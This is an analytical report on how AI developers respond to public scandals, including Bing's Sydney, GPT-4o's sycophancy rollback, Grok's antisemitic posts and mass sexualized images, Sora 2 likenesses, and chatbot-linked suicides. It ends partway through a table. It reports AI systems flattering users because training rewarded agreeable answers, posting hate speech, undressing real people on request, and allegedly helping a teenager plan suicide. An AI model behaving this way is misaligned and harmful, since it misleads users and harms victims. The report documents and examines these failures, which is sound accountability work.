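The Bing chatbot's strange behavior may have helped Bing attract users. On 8 March 2023, about a month after the chatbot's launch, Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, and that about a third of those who used the new version each day were new to Bing. By then, many people had heard of "Sydney", the persona associated with the strange behavior. But the chatbot would have attracted users even if it had behaved perfectly, and many of the newcomers probably never saw this behavior, because Microsoft had shortened the chatbot's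 conversations in mid-February.

Notoriety can bring in new users, which makes a safeguard less attractive to the developer if the safeguard would drive those users away. Suppose the invented social platform would earn $10 million from people drawn in by the outcry, but the restriction for teenagers would put them off. The cost of the restriction would then rise from $18 million to $28 million. That is more than the $22 million in losses it could prevent, so the platform would no longer have a financial reason to introduce it.

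## What do developers change, and how quickly?

After an outcry, a developer can apologise, blame someone else, change the product or promise to change it later. The incident databases show which of these responses the press reports most often, but timelines of individual cases are better evidence of how quickly companies act and whether the changes last.

### Responses in the incident databases

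In 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) began tagging reports that contained an official public response from a company behind an incident. In March 2025, Richards and colleagues found that only 48 of the database's 962 incidents had any tagged reports. Most of the 163 tagged reports described something other than an official response, such as the reactions of victims and lawmakers or a comment that a journalist had requested. For example, after claims that AI had written some *Sports Illustrated* articles, the magazine's publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them.

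Richards and colleagues found that only five of the tagged reports were official responses. They give the total number of tagged reports as 64 in one place and 163 in another, but 163 is almost certainly right, because they also write that 97% of them did not meet the definition of an official response. They describe three incidents with official responses: a security robot's collision with a toddler, Microsoft's Tay chatbot, and Google's Gemini drawing racially diverse Nazis. In each case, the company said it would improve but did not explain what it would do differently.

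Companies probably respond more often than this count suggests, since they can change a product without making a statement, and editors can miss the statements they do make. An appendix to the paper lists blog posts in which Microsoft announced specific changes to the Bing chatbot.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers responses from anyone, including courts and regulators. The researchers had a language model read one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor. The model found a response in about 70% of the articles, and the researchers classified 6,893 entries.

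They started from a list of safety measures that researchers at MIT had compiled from published frameworks. Many of the reported responses did not fit this list, so they added four categories: restrictions on an AI system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance and denial. They also added investigation and training to the existing categories. The ranges below cover the three databases, and an entry can have several types of response.

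| Added type of response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and market restrictions | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training and support | 10.8–16.5% |
| Avoidance and denial | 3.3–4.4% |

The additions account for 37% to 42% of the labels the model assigned, but this includes investigation, the most common label. The four new categories alone account for 21% to 29%.

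Popchanovska and colleagues warn that companies may never have carried out some of the responses the press reported. They label promises and finished changes the same way. The technology site CNET, for example, told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

Some labels are also misleading. ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as having killed two of his sons, and the labelling model classified one entry on the case as a restriction. But the restriction in that entry's article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

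The study used only the first article linked to each incident, so it would usually miss a change that came months later. It probably also undercounts avoidance, because a company's silence rarely makes the news.

### Deny, diminish or rebuild

The communication researcher Timothy Coombs divides companies' public responses to a crisis into three main groups. A company can deny responsibility, for instance by attacking its accuser or blaming someone else. It can diminish the crisis by making excuses or arguing that the harm was small. Or it can rebuild its reputation by apologising or paying compensation.

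Coombs advises companies to accept more responsibility when the public holds them more responsible, as it tends to do after repeated failures. A denial that nobody believes can further damage a company's reputation. If companies follow this advice, they should make fuller amends when their responsibility is clearer.

The data from Richards and colleagues seem at first to contradict this prediction. Responsibility should be clearest when one company both built and deployed the system. These cases made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Cases in which nobody knew the developer or deployer made up 9% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response.

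However, most of these responses came from people other than the developer. When fake nude pictures of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, the database recorded the reactions of parents, police and lawmakers. No developer had been identified, so none could make amends. The figures therefore show that people react strongly when there is no obvious company to hold responsible, but they are a poor measure of how companies behave.

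Individual cases are more useful, though they support different conclusions. Microsoft's response to Tay fits the prediction quite well, because the company first blamed users and then apologised once it was clear that its own design had failed. Air Canada's response fits less well. Its website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's rules. Popchanovska and colleagues report that the airline admitted the mistake and promised to update the chatbot, but refused him a refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

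Lawyers may advise a company to deny responsibility even when an apology would help its reputation, because an admission can be used against it in court. Fixing the product is less risky in this respect, so a company may fix it without making amends to anyone.

A developer's response may also depend on how powerful the victim is. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft opened an investigation within a month of one of its systems harming an organisation, but published only a blog post in response to the harm caused by its chatbot Tay. They call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases.

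### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Over the weekend, people posted examples on X. In one, ChatGPT approved of a user's choice to save a toaster instead of five animals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model could also fuel anger, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions.

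On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, he promised some fixes that day and others during the week. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday it announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and admitted it had fallen short.

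Willison (2025) compared ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the first fix and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction had not caused the problem, although one of its employees had blamed the prompt. It also confirmed that the new prompt was a temporary measure until the rollback was complete.

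The main cause was probably how OpenAI had trained the model. For this update, it had added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this score rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction, and later said that doing so was "the wrong call".

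Public criticism probably contributed to the rollback. The update had done well on OpenAI's pre-release measures, and more thumbs-up ratings might only have made it look better. Users posting on X pointed out problems that those ratings had missed. But OpenAI was also monitoring internal signals that weekend, and its testers' earlier doubts may have made it more willing to believe the complaints. The company might have withdrawn the update without an outcry, though perhaps more slowly.

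OpenAI then promised to test new models for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as a reason to block its release, even if users liked the model. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

Outsiders can easily see whether OpenAI announces its updates, but it is hard for them to tell whether its managers would hold back a popular model because a few testers felt uneasy. OpenAI kept at least part of its promise, since its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included test results for sycophancy.

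### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem ended within a few hours. Two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It had given a similar explanation for another episode in February.

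This time xAI also promised to prevent a repeat. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, stop employees from changing a prompt without a review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

In June 2025, Elon Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it wrote that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. By 6 July, xAI had added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok stopped posting text that afternoon and that xAI removed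 the instruction the same day. The company also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

xAI later gave a more complicated explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines through experiments. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. As a result, if people in a conversation were posting hate speech, Grok tended to join in.

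xAI had not fully kept its promises from May. Willison noticed that the line about offending people did not appear in any of the prompts that xAI had published. The monitoring team, if it was fully working by then, did not stop the posts until the afternoon after the update. It is less clear whether the review of prompt changes failed. Reviewers may have missed the old instructions, but xAI had deliberately added the line about politically incorrect claims.

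A faulty prompt may not have been the whole problem. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into racism, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. Musk wrote on 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative, that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. He expected the next model to be much better.

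xAI apologised "deeply" that day. This partly fits Coombs's theory, since Grok had now caused several scandals and xAI controlled both the model and its instructions. But the company still presented the episode as an accident, and Musk had earlier said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the blame on users. In Coombs's terms, xAI was rebuilding and diminishing at the same time.

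Within about a week of the change, Grok's prompt again allowed politically incorrect answers, according to two articles in The Decoder that suggest slightly different dates. *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI brought back a prompt with this permission on 15 July. *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes a revised prompt that still allowed such answers if Grok had "empirical evidence".

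The New York Times also tested different versions of Grok's prompt on 41 political questions. By 11 July, updates to the prompt had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The outcry had stopped Grok from praising Hitler, but xAI continued to use the prompt to make Grok's answers more conservative.

The publicity also created a new problem. When users asked the next version, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the internet, found posts about "MechaHitler", and sometimes gave that name as its answer. On 15 July, xAI announced that it had changed the prompt again to tell Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

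### OpenAI's limits on likenesses in Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Users could upload their own face and voice and decide who could put them in videos. OpenAI required consent for videos of living public figures but allowed videos of "historical figures", including people who had died fairly recently.

Users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead celebrities. On 6 October Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. King's daughter Bernice then asked people to stop making AI videos of her father too.

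On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would no longer generate videos of him while the company improved its safeguards for historical figures. OpenAI also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block those figures' likenesses. It argued that there were strong free speech reasons to let people depict historical figures, but that families should ultimately have control.

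The link to the complaints is unusually clear here because OpenAI announced the change jointly with the estate and said it was acting at the estate's request. But the estate could also have complained privately and threatened to sue, so public anger may not have been decisive. The new rule also helps some families more than others, because a famous person's estate can have staff who watch for abuse and contact OpenAI, while the relatives of a less famous person may never learn that a video exists.

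Sora also produced videos of living people who had not agreed to appear in them. The actor Bryan Cranston found that it had generated his voice and likeness, and took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI already had a rule against such videos, so it had to enforce that rule better rather than change it, as it had done in King's case.

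### Which changes take hours and which take months?

The table gives the approximate date each outcry began and the first change that users could notice or the company announced. It covers only well-known cases in which the developer acted, so it can't show how often developers do nothing.

| Episode | Outcry | First change | What the developer changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's "Sydney" | 15–16 February 2023 | 17 February 2023 | Product rules: shorter chats | Microsoft relaxed the limits from the following week |
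| Gemini's pictures of people | 21 February 2024 | 22 February 2024 | Product rules: feature switched off | Google began restoring it in August 2024 |
| Grok and "white genocide" | 14 May 2025 | 14 May 2025 | System prompt | Yes, but new problems with the prompt followed in July |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 26–27 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | System prompt, then a rollback | Yes |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 8 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | System prompt; text replies paused | Partly: a similar instruction returned within about a week |
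| Meta's chatbot rules for children | 14 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | Training; access to some characters | Meta added stricter limits in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT and teenagers | 26 August 2025 | Late September 2025 | Product rules: parental controls | Yes, with later additions |
| Dr King in Sora 2 | 6–7 October 2025 | 16 October 2025 | Filter | Still in place at the end of the month |
| Grok's images of undressed people | Early January 2026 | 9 January 2026 | Product rules: subscribers only | X tightened the rules within a week |

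In these cases, the quickest changes were new prompts, restrictions on features and a rollback. A rollback would have been of little use for Sora 2, because it had allowed videos of dead celebrities from the start.

The type of change determines the minimum time a company needs to act, but the company may take longer. X needed very little engineering to restrict Grok's images to subscribers, yet did so only after the images had been spreading for days. OpenAI could probably also have blocked videos of King sooner. Both companies may have spent more time deciding what to allow than building the safeguard.

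Retraining a model takes longer than rewriting its prompt. When Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, xAI rewrote the prompt while it was still working on a fix to the model, according to The Decoder. Meta made its announcement quickly in August 2025, but it was still training its chatbots at the time.

Quick changes, such as edits to a system prompt, are often easy to reverse, and users may not notice the reversal unless the developer publishes its prompts. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. Editing the system prompt is therefore useful in an emergency, but a company can cause a new failure while trying to fix an old one.

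## What happened after Grok undressed people on X?

On 24 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures and videos on the platform. They could edit other people's posts as well as their own, and did not need the original poster's permission.

According to *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), a growing number of users had been making pictures of scantily clad people with Grok since about 20 December, and requests to undress women and girls rose sharply between 28 and 31 December. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before this post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December,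 about fourteen times as many. Musk's post probably encouraged more requests, but they were already rising, so it can't account for all of the growth.

### Making and publishing in one step

Grok posted its images as public replies, so requesting an image also published it. Someone who makes a fake nude with a separate app can keep it private, and if they try to post it, the website can reject it.

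*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person calling on Grok was not the original poster. These figures cover every use of Grok, including plain questions, but at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless changes, such as making them appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests, and Grok carried them out.

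### Two weeks of condemnation

Governments reacted within days. On 2 January India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about obscene content, and French prosecutors promised to investigate. Musk responded to the affair that day with a laughing emoji. The next day he warned users against making illegal content, and Malaysia's communications regulator said it would investigate. On 5 January a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, called the images "illegal" and "disgusting". The British media regulator, Ofcom, said it had urgently contacted X and xAI. By 6 January, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) described a backlash from governments around the world.

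X had a reason to hesitate, because the attention was bringing people to the site. According to Conger and colleagues, X's head of product wrote on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. Investors seem to have applied little public pressure. Harrison Dupré notes that when The Atlantic asked many X investors, including BlackRock and Sequoia Capital, whether they endorsed this use of Grok, none answered.

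### How many images did Grok make?

Bouchaud published the first large count on 5 January. A Google model had sorted 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The model classified 2% of all the images as showing someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal attire.

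Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Grok's account had posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, according to a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. TechSpot adds that the other leading websites for such images together averaged 79 an hour.

The best-known estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate on 22 January. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives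 the counts behind the headline:

- 12,995 of the 20,000 images were sexualised. That is 65%, and 65% of 4.6 million is about 3 million.
- 101 of the 20,000 were sexualised images that probably showed children. That is 0.5%, or about 23,000 images.

The sample is so large that chance could put the first estimate off by only about 30,000 either way. The second is based on just 101 images, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly.

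The Center's definition affects the figures more than chance does. It covers images whether or not the person was real or had agreed, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. Not all of the 3 million images were therefore non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), though many surely were. Writers who repeat the figures sometimes overstate them. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's definition includes children in swimwear, which the law may treat differently.

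Conger and colleagues based their conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women on 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. Such images made up at least 41% of the total. Bouchaud's figures imply a similar share, since 81% of 53% is 43%. The two teams used different samples and software, so a gross error in either result is unlikely.

### The paid limit and the wider restrictions

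On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users. Critics objected that subscribers could still use them to undress people. AI Forensics wrote in *Grok Unleashed Updated* that X "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". According to Harrison Dupré, the website version of Grok was also still making such images for free.

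The limit did have an effect, however. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody had subscribed to make them, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. But the limit did not protect a woman whose abuser was willing to pay, and it let X earn money from him.

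Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend of 10 and 11 January. (In Harrison Dupré's timeline they blocked X itself, but AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes bans on Grok.) Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January.

That same day X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The measures applied to all users worldwide, including subscribers. X and xAI also said they would block users from generating such images in places where the law forbids them.

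The second promise was clearly a response to legal pressure, since it depended on what local law allowed. The cause of the first is harder to establish. X made that promise within days of the bans and the British investigation, after nearly two weeks of public anger had led it only to restrict the feature to paying users. This timing suggests that legal pressure mattered here too, but a filter for edited pictures takes time to build, and X may have started work on it in early January.

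In a second count, AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, just as X was announcing its new measures. Limiting image generation to paying subscribers would reduce the number of images, but it would change the share only if subscribers requested different kinds of images from other users. X had probably begun blocking some requests before the announcement, although the craze may also have been fading.

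### What reporters could still make

Reporters began testing the new restrictions immediately. By 15 January, Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge had found that Grok's separate app and website still produced realistic nude images of real people. A reporter from The Verge tested Grok with photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* says that Grok undressed him for free in the app, in the chatbot window on X, and on the website, which did not require an account.

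Other tests had similar results. AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reports that the "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. It is unclear how many of the people were real, because xAI allowed adult content and some users will have asked for invented characters. More seriously, Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

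On 3 February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described a test by nine of its reporters, in which Grok sometimes made sexualised images even after they told it that the person did not consent. That part of the product therefore cannot have had much of a safeguard against NSII. Grok's public account had improved, though, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that it was no longer producing "the same flood" of sexualised images.

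Most of these gaps were outside the public Grok reply account, which was the part of the product X had promised to fix. Users could still make an image in the app and then post it somewhere, but they again had to do this in separate steps. That slows abuse and keeps it out of the victim's replies. It also makes the abuse much harder for outsiders to count, so X had less reason to fear another headline about millions of images.

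Some press coverage of the problem continued. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-made content was still available on Grok's platform.

### What remained in February and March

The most careful measurement comes from Fontana and colleagues, who began collecting Grok's public replies weeks after the restrictions. They had asked X for data in late 2025 under an EU rule that gives researchers access to large platforms. After X refused, they set up ten accounts that checked Grok's replies at random times each day. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations, 51,477 of which contained an image made by Grok. They could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of these.

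A language model that can also read images flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for NSII and Grok seemed to have complied. One researcher reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526. The team used a single reviewer to limit the number of people who had to look at disturbing images. The rest is simple division:

- 1,526 ÷ 50,041 = 3.05%
- In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture and may have consented. Without them, 1,469 ÷ 50,041 = 2.94%.

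Some of the 1,436 conversations with missing images may have contained NSII, since X or the users may have deleted pictures because they were abusive. Even if all of them did, the share would be 5.8% (2,962 of 51,477). The model may also have missed some cases, though a check of 200 conversations suggests that it missed few.

The confirmed cases averaged 41 a day. The real number was higher because the accounts captured only part of Grok's activity, but nobody outside the company knows how much higher.

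About 86% of the conversations had a single target, and 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The model classed 25% of the targets as content creators, 24% as celebrities and 23% as private individuals. These shares are unreliable, because the model assigned the right role in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked, and often confused private individuals with content creators. But the abuse clearly extended beyond a few stars, since the most frequent named targets, the singer Billie Eilish and the actress Sydney Sweeney, each appeared in only 28 conversations. Elon Musk was also among the most frequent named targets.

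The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts, and the nine most active were responsible for a fifth of the cases, or about 34 each. X could have found those nine accounts because the images were public and the users had to be subscribers. It could have banned them without affecting anyone else, though some of the users would no doubt have come back under other names.

The kinds of request also suggest that the January safeguard was narrow. X had promised to stop edits that put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", the kind that had angered the public. In February and March, only about 5% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear. Most involved other changes to clothing, often made in several small steps that can each look harmless. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms check the whole conversation, including the original photograph, before publishing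 an edited image.

### How far did the abuse fall?

Anyone who puts the published figures side by side will see what looks like an enormous improvement.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised people of any age or sex | 65% of images |
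| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Under 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | Requests for NSII that Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% of conversations with images |

The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't establish a fall of 95%. The Center counted any image of a person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had made it. Nobody applied this stricter test to a sample from early January, so the starting point is unknown. The fall was 95% if 60% of Grok's images would have met the test then, but 70% if 10% would have.

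The two counts by AI Forensics are the only ones that used the same measure before and after X's changes. In them, the share of images showing people in revealing clothing fell from about half to under a tenth. Neither count measured abuse, so both included images that users had requested of themselves, for example in swimming trunks.

The total number of images probably fell along with the share. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok asked for an image. In the later sample, Grok had made an image in only 2.5% of conversations. The first figure includes requests that Grok refused, but this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The number of abusive images on X therefore very likely fell a great deal between early January and March. There isn't enough data to calculate the percentage drop, or to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of users losing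 interest.

### Investigations without a verdict

X had made its main changes by the middle of January, but the official investigations have taken much longer. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom was still issuing updates on it in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content* (2026).

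The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The main question is whether X properly assessed and reduced those risks before it added Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). By 3 December the Commission had not reached a decision.

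Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service. If the Commission accepts Vergnolle's reading, companies will find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their risk reports. American officials are pressing Europe to enforce the law less strictly, which may affect the outcome.

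In California, Bonta followed his announcement with a letter on 16 January, in which he demanded an immediate end to creating and distributing such images. Victims have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI on 15 January over deepfakes of her, including one that used a photograph of her at 14. The company countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service.

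Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster than any of the regulators that can impose large fines. A government can block a website in a day and lift the block once the company makes promises, as both countries did within weeks. A fine takes longer because it requires evidence that will survive an appeal. X had not yet had to pay Ofcom or the Commission anything when it tightened its rules in January, so any influence they had on that change came from what they might do later.

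### New laws on undressing tools

The outcry also influenced lawmakers. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to ban AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. They added the ban to a bill meant to simplify the EU's AI Act. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban covers systems built for this purpose and those that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such material. The second category matters for Grok because it is a general chatbot, not a nudify app.

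The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For adults, it covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing the person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the ban may not cover much of what caused the outcry unless courts read "intimate parts" broadly.

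Enforcement has barely begun. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban. The Commission has also formally asked Apple, Google and Meta, which are easier to reach than the operators of anonymous websites, how they are preventing the spread of such tools.

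Britain planned its own ban by the end of 2026. The Next Web points out that such bans target finished apps, not the models behind them. AI Forensics tested image tools on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and found that only 3% moderated their output. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited non-consensual sexual images. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

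The United States acted earlier, with the federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them after a complaint. This requirement addresses a failure found in an earlier test, which Fontana and colleagues cite. Researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported for breach of copyright.

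The states have also passed many laws on the subject. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reviews 63 of them along with the federal act. Several make it a crime to create such an image but don't clearly define who counts as its creator. In Grok's case, that could be the user who made the request or the company whose model generated the image. Ding and colleagues count eleven kinds of technology that support this abuse, including search engines, app stores and payment services, and argue that when one site or app is removed, another usually takes its place. In 2018, for example, Reddit banned a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to a new site called MrDeepFakes, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023.

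*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) found, according to Fontana and colleagues, that the new US Take It Down Act had not reduced activity on three forums where people make and share NSII. MrDeepFakes closed in the month the Act became law, so users moving from it to the three forums may have hidden a fall in activity among existing members. The study also appeared before platforms' duty to remove images began in May 2026, so it could not measure the effect of that duty. Regular members of such forums are probably the people a law is least likely to deter. Many of those who asked Grok for a picture in January were joining a craze on a mainstream platform and may be easier to deter.

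## What happened after chatbots were linked to suicides and shootings?

When a chatbot's user dies by suicide or kills other people, outsiders often learn what the chatbot wrote only months later, from a lawsuit or a leak, whereas anyone on X could see Grok's images as they appeared. Many of these lawsuits end in a settlement, so no court decides whether the allegations were true.

### Two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides

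Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to its chatbots before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death, according to KPUG 1170's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

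Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so her case ended without a ruling on whether the chatbot had caused the death.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four months after he died. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages but no one had intervened.

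OpenAI admitted the same day that, in general, ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. But in its November reply to the lawsuit, the company denied that the chatbot had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

### Safeguards announced close to the lawsuits

Both companies announced safeguards within days of a lawsuit or a proposed law.

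| Event | Date | Announcement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
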